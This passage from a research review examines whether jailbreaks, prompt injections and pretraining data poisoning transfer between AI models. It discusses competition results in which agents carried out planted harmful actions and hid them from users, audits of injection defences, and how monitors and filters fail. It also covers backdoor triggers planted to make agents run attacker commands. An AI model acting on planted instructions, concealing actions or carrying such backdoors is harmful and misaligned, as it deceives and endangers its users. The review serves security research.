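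Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the search may have too many possible images to choose from. The text attacks of 2023 chose 20 fragments from a vocabulary of at most 160,000, which allows roughly $10^{100}$ combinations. A 512 by 512 pixel image, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, allows about $10^{2{,}000{,}000}$. So many images break any given model that the search can succeed without finding one that exploits a general weakness. This would explain why breaking eight models took no longer than breaking one. Adding models helped only when they were near-copies of the target. Images optimised on eight near-copies scored close to a direct attack, except against the two-stage model.

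If the search is at fault, a better search should restore transfer without any change to the models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) claims to have done this. It attributes earlier failures to an objective with many sharp peaks and dips, which made images overfit the surrogate, and reports that limiting the images and smoothing the objective greatly improved transfer. This diagnosis is close to what Demontis and colleagues had said about irregular surrogates. It also means that the failures of 2024 are poor evidence that vision-language models are safe from attacks built on surrogates, which Schaeffer and colleagues were careful not to claim.

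*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with text. The paper examines defences against indirect prompt injection. These defences train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the documents it reads. In the main tests, the planted instruction told the model to print one harmless word, so success was easy to judge. Earlier evaluations had reported success rates near zero. Yang and colleagues made the search for attacks more effective by using versions of the model saved during its defence training, and raised the success rate to as much as 96 per cent against SecAlign, a leading defence.

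They then tested whether attacks transferred from a surrogate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they had trained with SecAlign. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to which Meta had added an updated form of the same defence. A single string developed on the surrogate with the improved search succeeded in 63.9 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval about 57 to 70), while strings from the standard search succeeded in none. Both tests used the same two models, so the models' degree of similarity does not explain why the standard search failed.

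The audit is another case in which a weak attack sets the ceiling of the gap-closed measure too low. Yang and colleagues gave the standard search the target's weights and started it from its own failed string, and it succeeded on none of the test cases after 5,000 steps. The attack that used only a surrogate did better than this one, which makes the ratio meaningless. When they started from the transferred string instead, five steps with the target's weights raised its success rate from 63.9 to 78.3 per cent. If attackers without a surrogate would never have succeeded, which the audit did not measure, the gap closed is 63.9/78.3, or about 0.82.

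Outsiders can't access a closed model's intermediate versions, but anyone can train a published defence into an open-weight model and save its intermediate versions. This gives attackers an advantage against defences whose method is public, but helps less against a company that keeps its defence training secret.

### Models that process the same input differently

Yang and colleagues also tried surrogates built from other companies' models, Mistral and Qwen. Attacks optimised on these succeeded 0 per cent of the time against the Llama-based target. The researchers had trained the same defences into all three families, and all three were vulnerable to the improved search, so neither a missing defence nor a weak search obviously explains the failure. That leaves some difference in how the models process text.

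One possible reason attacks fail to carry over is that models use different tokenisers. A program that optimises a string chooses it fragment by fragment, and another model's tokeniser may split the same characters differently. This has little effect on ordinary sentences, since every model has seen the words in many contexts, but a nonsense string may depend on its exact fragments. The tokeniser can't be the whole explanation, because strings developed on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5, which splits text differently. Differences in pretraining data, and in the internal states that result from it, are other possible reasons. The audit cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot measure how much model family and type of defence each contributed, because the successful surrogate shared both with the target. It does show that a shared defence was not enough by itself.

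The two-stage model in the vision study isolates the cause better. It started from the same parts as the attacked model but was trained in a different order. The first stage adjusted only the connector, and the second adjusted the connector and the language model together. No attack transferred to it, even from eight near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way a model feeds image information into its language part is critical for transfer. An outsider could know a closed model's vision network and language model and still not know this. The result is hard to extend to text, which doesn't pass through a connector.

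In their benchmark tests, Angell and colleagues found no pair of very similar models with a low transfer score. Optimised inputs seem to need greater similarity between models to transfer, perhaps because nothing steers the search program away from a model's quirks.

### What a shared refusal recipe predicts

Some attack strings work across model families, so quirks of individual models can't be all that matters. Part of the reason may be that developers teach refusal in similar ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training is often shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. After those, the trained model writes much as the base model would. The paper shows that a model without safety training becomes about as safe as a trained one when it is made more likely to begin with a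 refusal. A model with shallow safety training can pass ordinary tests before release, but its protection fails if anything leads it to begin with something other than a refusal.

Optimised strings exploit this weak point, because the search usually looks for inputs that make a compliant opening likely. Models that share a shallow recipe should therefore be vulnerable to the same kind of attack, but not necessarily to the same string, since each may need a different input to change its first few words. The fine-tuned models of Meade and colleagues fit this pattern. Nearly all were easy to break directly, and strings from other models worked on them more often than on preference-trained models, though not always.

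Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside four models to see what successful strings have in common. They used the refusal direction, which other researchers had introduced in 2024. It is the average internal state over a set of harmful requests minus the average over harmless ones:

$$v = \overline{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

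Adding $v$ to a model's internal state makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes it comply with harmful ones. If $a$ is the internal state at the end of a request and $a'$ is the state with a string appended, the string pushes the model away from refusal by $a \cdot v - a' \cdot v$.

For each of 100 harmful requests, Ball and colleagues developed 100 strings per model, then tried every string on the other 99 requests, giving 990,000 combinations per model. The best overall predictor of success was how far a string pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. Taken by itself, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 and about 35 on Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between the new request and the original explained at most 5 per cent of the variation. In three of the four models, strings were also less likely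 to work on requests that lay further along the refusal direction to begin with, after allowing for the other factors.

These results concern transfer between requests within one model. For transfer between models, the study tested one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Strings from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and a larger push was again associated with success. From Qwen to Llama, successes were so rare that the analysis found no significant pattern. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two, so the asymmetry may arise because Qwen is easier to attack, as it did for image classifiers. Another possible explanation is that a string must exploit something more general to overcome strong refusals, which would make a well-trained open-weight model the better surrogate. One pair of models is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

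The researchers also changed the search to reward a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six settings raised the success rate from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent, while the two strongest lowered it to below 1.4. Both rates are low, even though the attacker had the model's weights. An outsider cannot measure the push in a closed model, and would have to hope that a string that moves the surrogate away from refusal does the same to the target.

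*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a follow-up to the work on shallow training, bears on how long this common weakness will last. It found that the internal signal separating harmful from harmless conversations is concentrated at the markers that open the assistant's turn, and is much weaker in the words of the answer. When the researchers reinserted the markers partway through a harmful answer, the signal was present there too, and it was clearer the longer the answer had run. So a model can carry a usable signal of harm throughout an answer, even when its refusals depend on the opening.

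*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallow, but proposes a different fix, which is to train a model to assess the conversation and state a decision before it answers. The paper compares the trained model's probabilities at each position with those of a version without this training, and finds the largest differences around the decision rather than in the first few fragments. If closed developers adopt this kind of training and open-weight developers do not, surrogates will become worse guides to closed models' refusals, even if the rest of the training recipe stays the same.

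### Transfer as a warning signal

Some attacks have transferred between model families in recent tests, though the evidence needs careful interpretation. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) used three automated attack methods to produce 30,000 jailbreaks for Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium, then tried them on six much smaller models with 125 million to 1 billion weights. Transfer varied widely between pairs, but jailbreaks often drew at least a few harmful answers from a small model across 20 attempts, while ordinary questions drew almost none.

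Cai and colleagues used this to build a filter. A small model drafts 20 answers to each incoming message, a safety classifier checks the drafts, and the system blocks the message if more than 15 per cent of them look harmful. With the better of two small models, the filter let through fewer attacks than a classifier that read only the message. The reduction averaged 57 per cent for the attack method of Zou and colleagues and about 8 per cent for another method. Both the filter and the classifier accepted 98 per cent of harmless messages.

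The comparison with ordinary questions does not show that the optimised part of the jailbreak transferred. OPT-125M, one of the filter's two small models, is a text predictor without refusal training, and may well produce harmful text when asked directly. Measuring transfer would require a baseline of harmful requests without the optimised text, like the one Meade and colleagues used. Whether the attack transferred hardly matters for the filter, because a harmful draft is a reason to block the message either way.

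## Do weaker models reveal how the best-defended ones fail?

The jailbreaks that Cai and colleagues collected carried over from large models to much smaller, less protected ones. An attacker who practises on an open-weight model usually needs jailbreaks to transfer the other way, because the closed models most worth attacking tend to have the strongest defences. Two public competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, show how much the direction matters.

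### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the more recent competition, in which 464 participants tried to mislead AI agents with planted instructions. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was partway through a job for a user, such as sorting email, fixing code or using a booking website, and the attacker controlled one piece of material that the agent would read next. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

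The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of that difference arises because an attempt counted as a success only if the model also hid the harmful action. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 did so in about 2 per cent of attempts and hid it in about a quarter of those. If only the harmful action counted, Gemini would be about eight times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 instead of 17 times.

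These rates apply to the models alone rather than to the services customers use, because companies switched off their filters at the organisers' request. Most of the models also ran without step-by-step reasoning. Attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers seldom do. However, the website gave the models random names that differed between participants, so attackers did not know which model they were attacking and could not use what they had read about Claude or Gemini. The competition is therefore a poor test of inferred knowledge in general, but it can still show whether success on one model predicts success on another.

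### Attacks that carry over in one direction

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran these on the 13 original models and two more, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. Four models that cannot process images received only the 2,449 attacks that did not require images. The table shows the results for some groups of attacks, grouped by the model on which they first succeeded.

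| Attacks that had worked on | Number | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% when repeated | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had succeeded against the strongest model worked on every other model about half the time or more. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The organisers published 95 of the attacks on Qwen3 VL, none of which had worked on any closed model.

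It is tempting to conclude that weak models say nothing about strong ones, but the asymmetry would appear even if they said something. Suppose that people try 1,000 attacks on two models, that 300 beat the weak one and 10 beat the strong one, and that 7 beat both. Then

$$P(\text{weak} \mid \text{strong}) = \frac{7}{10} = 70\% \qquad\qquad P(\text{strong} \mid \text{weak}) = \frac{7}{300} \approx 2.3\%$$

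If the two models' failures were unrelated, the figures would be 30 and 1 per cent. Success on either model therefore multiplies the chance of success on the other by the same factor, about 2.3. An attacker who practises on the weak model more than doubles the chance of success on the strong one, but still fails 98 times in 100.

The same calculation for Opus 4.5 is rough. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on it, and at least 22 of those were among its own 44. Between 1 and 2 per cent of the attacks from other models therefore worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5 per cent of ordinary attempts. This comparison slightly overstates how well attacks transfer, because the ordinary attempts include first drafts that participants abandoned. Most of the gain came from attacks that had already beaten strong models, especially Sonnet 4.5.

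None of the 276 attacks practised on Qwen3 VL succeeded. This rules out a large benefit from the practice but can't distinguish a small one from none. If the attacks had only matched the 0.5 per cent success rate of ordinary attempts, there would have been about a one in four chance that all of them failed. If practice had doubled that rate to 1 per cent, the chance would still have been about 6 per cent.

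### A common weakness or stronger attacks?

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked across scenarios with almost no rewording. They converted each successful attack into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped attacks whose lists were very close. The largest group contained 63 near-identical attacks, which had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They take this spread as a sign that the weakness lies in something major models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions.

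The group is less universal than it sounds, because its 63 attacks can cover at most a third of the 189 combinations of 21 scenarios and nine models. One participant wrote all 63. That person presumably found a template that worked and tried it wherever the competition allowed, so the template's wide reach partly reflects persistence. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of all activity, and anyone could take an idea that had worked on one model and try it on another.

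This reuse also affects the transfer table. An "Opus 4.5 attack" is one that succeeded on Opus 4.5, but participants may have developed it on other models. If a participant refined an attack on three weaker models before it beat Opus 4.5, its later success on those three is unsurprising.

The 44 attacks are also a small sample, so their 44 per cent success rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and more if several attacks came from one person. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Those may have been the easiest scenarios for every model, which would partly explain the high transfer rates. These problems could not plausibly account for the whole gap between 0 and 44 per cent, so the asymmetry is real, though its size is uncertain.

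A simpler explanation than a shared weakness is that the 44 were just stronger attacks. To make this precise, give every attack $a$ a strength $s_a$ and every model $m$ a resistance $r_m$, and let the probability of success depend only on the difference:

$$P(a \text{ succeeds on } m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - r_m)}}$$

If a weak model has resistance 1 and a strong one has resistance 5, an attack of strength 2 succeeds 73 per cent of the time on the weak model and 5 per cent on the strong one. An attack of strength 5 succeeds 98 per cent of the time on the weak model and 50 per cent on the strong one. The formula reproduces the main pattern in the table, although it contains no measure of how similar the models are.

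The formula is still compatible with a common weakness, because it assumes that a single scale of attack strength applies to every model. If the models had nothing in common, there would be no reason to expect an attack that was strong against Claude to be strong against Gemini. The formula does undercut another claim by Dziemian and colleagues, that strong and weak models fail in "qualitatively different" ways, since on a single scale they differ only in degree. The formula doesn't show why the models share this scale. Similar training could explain it, and so could the common-task view, on which an attacker needs no knowledge of the target.

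A single scale does not explain all the results, however. It predicts that attacks strong enough to beat Opus 4.5 would almost always beat the weakest models, but the highest success rate was 81 per cent. Some of the 44 attacks may have depended on quirks of Opus 4.5, or on luck, since each was run only once per model. The most effective tricks also differed between model families. Claude and GPT models shared a weakness to one kind of disguise, while open-weight models were more susceptible to methods that did not rank high overall.

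A cleaner experiment would have each attacker practise on one fixed model before trying the others. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did roughly this with automated attackers. It found that practice on weak models barely helped against the strongest, while practice on one strong model carried over to six others.

### The 2025 competition and later tests

Gray Swan held an earlier, larger competition in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Participants could attack directly in the chat or through planted material. Planted instructions worked 27.1 per cent of the time and direct attacks 5.7 per cent.

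The organisers then ran 4,700 selected attacks on 19 models. As in 2026, attacks that had worked on more robust models transferred best, and attacks from almost any other model worked on the weakest ones. The organisers suggest using transfer as a proxy for an attack's strength, which is close to the single-scale explanation. But they also found that models from the same company, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, had similar vulnerabilities. One attack template worked in 58, 50 and 45 per cent of scenarios on three Gemini models, and in 33 per cent on both Cohere's Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These gaps are hard to interpret without knowing how easy each model was to attack in general.

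Neither competition found that more capable models were reliably safer. In the 2026 competition, the correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its vulnerability was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answered about 85 per cent of the questions correctly, yet attacks succeeded nearly twice as often on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training recipe than on its general ability. That makes similar capability a poor basis for choosing a surrogate.

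A company's place in the ranking can also change quickly. In the rerun, 45 per cent of attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. By December 2026, Google had the two best results on prompt injection in Gray Swan's new Frontier Hazard Tracker, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. An open-weight model from Nvidia was at the other end, at 94.3 per cent, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. These figures count success within 15 attempts, so they can't be compared with the competition's rates per attempt. If attempts were independent, a model with Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5 per cent per attempt would fail at least once in 15 attempts about 74 per cent of the time.

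Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this subject. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that the company uses competition data to train an automated attacker and a filter, and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gray Swan (2026) states that the company pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full control over the findings. Its commercial ties could affect which models and scenarios it chooses, but there is no obvious reason they would make attacks transfer in one direction.

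Open-weight models are not always the weaker ones. *aiXamine* (2026), a set of automated tests, scores two open-weight Qwen3.5 models above 99 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, ahead of Claude 4.5 at 98.5 and GPT-5 at 90.2. These are different Qwen models from the one in the competition, and the tests cover chat requests, not planted instructions. The competitions suggest that the most useful surrogate is one that is hard to beat. If these scores hold up against stronger attacks, such open-weight models would also help attackers, who could practise on a strong target in private.

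### One set of attacks, four different services

The competitions removed filters to compare models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, instead tested closed models through the programming interfaces that customers use, with whatever protections the companies had installed. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

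Timm and colleagues divided known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The 360 harmful requests covered five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks. They tried each attack on a few requests and used the full set only for attacks that did well. They call an attack a universal jailbreak if it works on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one area, so that an attacker can reuse it for new requests.

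| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The cost is roughly the price of trying one attack divided by the share of attacks that work, corrected for duplicate attacks. It corresponds to the term $c/p$ in the earlier formula for the cost of testing guesses. About one in 16 random attacks was a universal jailbreak on Grok, and about one in 56 was on Gemini.

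For the two models that nobody broke, the figure is only a lower bound, because after zero successes in 1,000 attempts the true share could still be one in 500 or none at all. The bound also depends on how long the testers searched, since ten times as many failed attempts would have raised it about tenfold for the same models. The gap of more than a hundredfold between Grok and the strongest models is therefore a minimum.

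*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would pay for one. Somebody without those tools would first have to build them. An expert would do better than the random search, as the expert column shows. The figures also leave out the formula's penalty for failed attempts that a company notices.

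Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, so including them might narrow the gaps in the ranking or change its order. In a check against human labels, the automated judge missed 23.6 per cent of real jailbreaks and counted 2.3 per cent of failures as successes, so the reported numbers of jailbreaks are probably too low.

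The cost of finding a jailbreak also doesn't measure how much harm it would do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a rating scale on which ease of discovery is one of four components. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the most important component is how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do by other means. A jailbreak that cost $58 to find matters little if it only gives access to information that a search engine would also find.

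### How filters and monitors separate similar models

All four companies sell large language models trained by the same general method, pretraining followed by post-training, yet the estimated cost of breaking them varies at least two hundredfold. The underlying models may still fail in similar ways, even though some services are much harder to attack than others.

A company can filter messages and answers, and can also have a monitor check the model's reasoning or internal states while it works. Timm and colleagues recommend such layers, arguing that each can cover gaps in the others. If two models share a weakness but only one has good filters, an outside test will find a large difference between them. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences, but its tests cover only the final answer, so they cannot identify which layer stopped an attack.

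An open-weight surrogate stands in for only one of these layers. Suppose an attack gets past the target model 40 per cent of the time and past a separate filter 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, it gets past both 4 per cent of the time. If the filter is a language model that fails on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as 10 per cent. A company can therefore weaken its defence by using a filter that resembles the model it guards.

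Other results suggest that the weaknesses of the two vulnerable services overlap only partly. Some techniques raised success on both Grok and Gemini in every area, while others helped in some areas and hurt in others. The ten combinations of these two models and five areas ranked in almost the same order of weakness under random and expert attacks (a correlation of 0.93), so the expert was exploiting weaknesses that random attacks had already found. Weaknesses also changed between versions of Grok. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was as weak or weaker in the other four areas.

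This unevenness matters differently for the two main kinds of attack. Someone seeking help with a weapon can choose the model, and *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a person refused by one company can move to the next. For that person, it hardly matters whether Grok's weaknesses reveal anything about Claude's. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page has to attack whatever model the victim uses. Transfer from a weak model to a strong one therefore matters more for indirect prompt injection, where the 2026 competition found it to be rare.

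### A minimum standard from existing defences

Companies mostly describe their safeguards in their own terms. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, criticises the lack of an agreed way to compare them. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a listed set of techniques reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

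The standard requires only protection that other companies have already achieved. FAR.AI says that several developers use the necessary defences in their products and have described them publicly, so a company that falls short cannot claim that the problem is unsolved. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, was pessimistic about such defences until recently, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, so some of the companies it ranks may also work with it.

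If every developer met the standard, the easiest jailbreaks would disappear and attackers would have fewer weak services to turn to, although the companies' defences might also become more alike. FAR.AI stresses that the standard does not guarantee security. The first version covers only fixed attacks. In the *aiXamine* tests, Gemini 3 scored 94.9 out of 100 against one set of fixed jailbreaks, but 20 against an automated attacker that revised its attempts after each answer. GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 75 on the same two tests.

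## Does shared training data let attackers act before a model exists?

The attacks covered so far mostly target finished models. A data poisoner instead plants text on the public web before the models trained on it exist. The attacker doesn't need a copy of those models or a similar model, and only needs to know that future models will be trained on text from that source.

The poisoners whom Muñoz-González and colleagues described needed a surrogate because they searched for the samples that would most harm a particular kind of classifier. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, assume an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, tokeniser, training recipe or other data. They assume only that the planted documents land at random positions in the pretraining text. In terms of $(D, X, f, w)$, this attacker knows exactly the tiny part of $D$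 they wrote and does not estimate the rest. Rival companies draw on much the same web pages, so one planted document can reach several of them.

A planted item changes a released model only if a crawler collects the page, the item survives filtering and deduplication, training on it affects the model, and the effect lasts through post-training.

| Condition | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Common Crawl's copies of the web | Companies' own crawlers, licensed and commissioned text |
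| Filtering and deduplication | The filters behind open collections such as FineWeb | The filters of closed developers |
| Effect on the model | Experiments on models with up to 13 billion weights | What happens in much larger closed models |
| Survival of post-training | The outline of the recipe, experiments on models with up to 7 billion weights | Closed developers' examples and later checks |

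### Getting into the training data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, checked whether an outsider could. They examined ten image datasets made up of lists of web addresses, where the content at an address can change after the list is published. For 60 dollars they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of the images in either of two large collections. They also estimated that well-timed edits could have put false text into 6.5 per cent of the documents in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, before allowing for edit limits and bans. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to alter than the English one. The researchers changed nothing, and found no sign in two of the image collections that anyone else had.

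Six of the ten datasets now come with a digital fingerprint of each image, so that a downloader can discard any that have changed. This check discards a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in one collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, because websites often resize or re-encode pictures. Three datasets released after the paper had no fingerprints.

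Carlini and colleagues considered general web crawls harder to protect, because nobody has a trusted copy to compare them with. Language models learn mostly from such crawls. Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, which include much of social media.

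Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders add to other people's pages would get through. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl. Without posting anything on real sites, they replaced those comments with planted text in their own copies of the pages. The step that extracts plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted items. The filters behind Dolma 3, an open training collection, then kept 5.5 per cent of what was left. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. The overall probability is

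$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13 per cent of crawled documents. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The filters did little to tell planted comments from ordinary ones, of which they kept 7.2 per cent.

The estimate could be too low, because an attacker would post only on pages that accept comments, which puts the chance per post closer to 4 per cent. It could also be too high, because many sites may have protections against automated posting that a saved copy of the page does not show. Text placed in online advertisements never reached the training data, because the crawler saves a page before the advertisements load.

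Developers increasingly have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. When Graf and colleagues tested this step, it removed planted nonsense but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Closed companies may use different crawlers and filters, so these percentages don't apply to them directly.

### How many documents it takes

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poisoned text as a share of the training data. Larger models train on more data, so a fixed share means more poisoned documents, which suggested that these models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce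 gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The researchers then continued training an existing 6.9-billion-weight model, this time planting a trigger that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the training data.

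If the number of documents needed to poison a model is nearly constant, the attacker also doesn't have to know the size of the training data, which closed companies keep secret. A larger dataset even helps, because it includes more of the web and so more of what the attacker has planted.

The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), how the requirement scales depends on the training regime. Souly and colleagues also planted simple behaviours, chosen because they could be measured without post-training, and did not test whether the effects would survive realistic safety training.

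### What post-training removes

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already tested whether poisoning survives later training in models with 600 million to 7 billion weights. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data to make the model useless on cue, change its beliefs, jailbreak it, or make it reveal its prompt. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after instruction and preference training. Making the model useless on cue worked even with 0.001 per cent of the data poisoned.

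Hu and colleagues studied a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned to link a trigger to a command that would run an attacker's program. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues computer commands. Each agent had 32 tries at every test prompt, and the attack counted as a success if any try produced a harmful command.

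| Model size (billion weights) | Trigger in the user's own request | Trigger planted in other material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents behaved normally, and their scores on ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The success figures are higher than a single-try rate would be because they count success in any of 32 tries. If every prompt were equally likely to succeed, 92.7 per cent would correspond to about 8 per cent per try. Hu and colleagues justify the measure by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

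The 0.1 per cent rate required about half a million documents. With 2,500, the planted trigger succeeded on 1.4 per cent of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20.0 per cent in the matching run at the 0.1 per cent rate. A run with 20 times as many documents gave 0.8 per cent, so these low figures are mostly noise. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to produce gibberish, but ten times that number produced very little of this more complicated behaviour.

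Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the poison, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite. Graf's team trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on planted text that favoured one of two rival companies. Before post-training, poison that made up 0.1 per cent of the data shifted every model's preference by about 19 to 21 percentage points. After instruction training on clean data, the shift was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest.

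The two studies used different post-training, and their model sizes hardly overlap. The type of effect may matter too. Clean conversations could weaken a crude preference for one company, but they never contain the trigger, so they would not correct the model's response to it. Neither study tested this explanation.

Text that nobody planted can also have lasting effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which does not study attacks, found that pretraining on different writing about AI changed how models behaved. These changes lasted through post-training and further harmless fine-tuning.

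### Are Russian websites poisoning chatbots?

The best-known possible case of data poisoning outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, and the network published over 3.6 million articles that year. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming". The group's researchers referred to the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

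In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, as The Decoder reported. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the content enters the chatbots' training data. But NewsGuard, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), referred to the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning pages that a chatbot finds by searching while it answers. Seeding search results can influence a finished model, so the conditions about filtering, training and post-training don't apply.

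Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that chatbots cite Kremlin-linked sites because of data voids, which are topics that few other sources cover. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to a summary by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The study is small, and Alyukov and colleagues claim only to have found little evidence of grooming.

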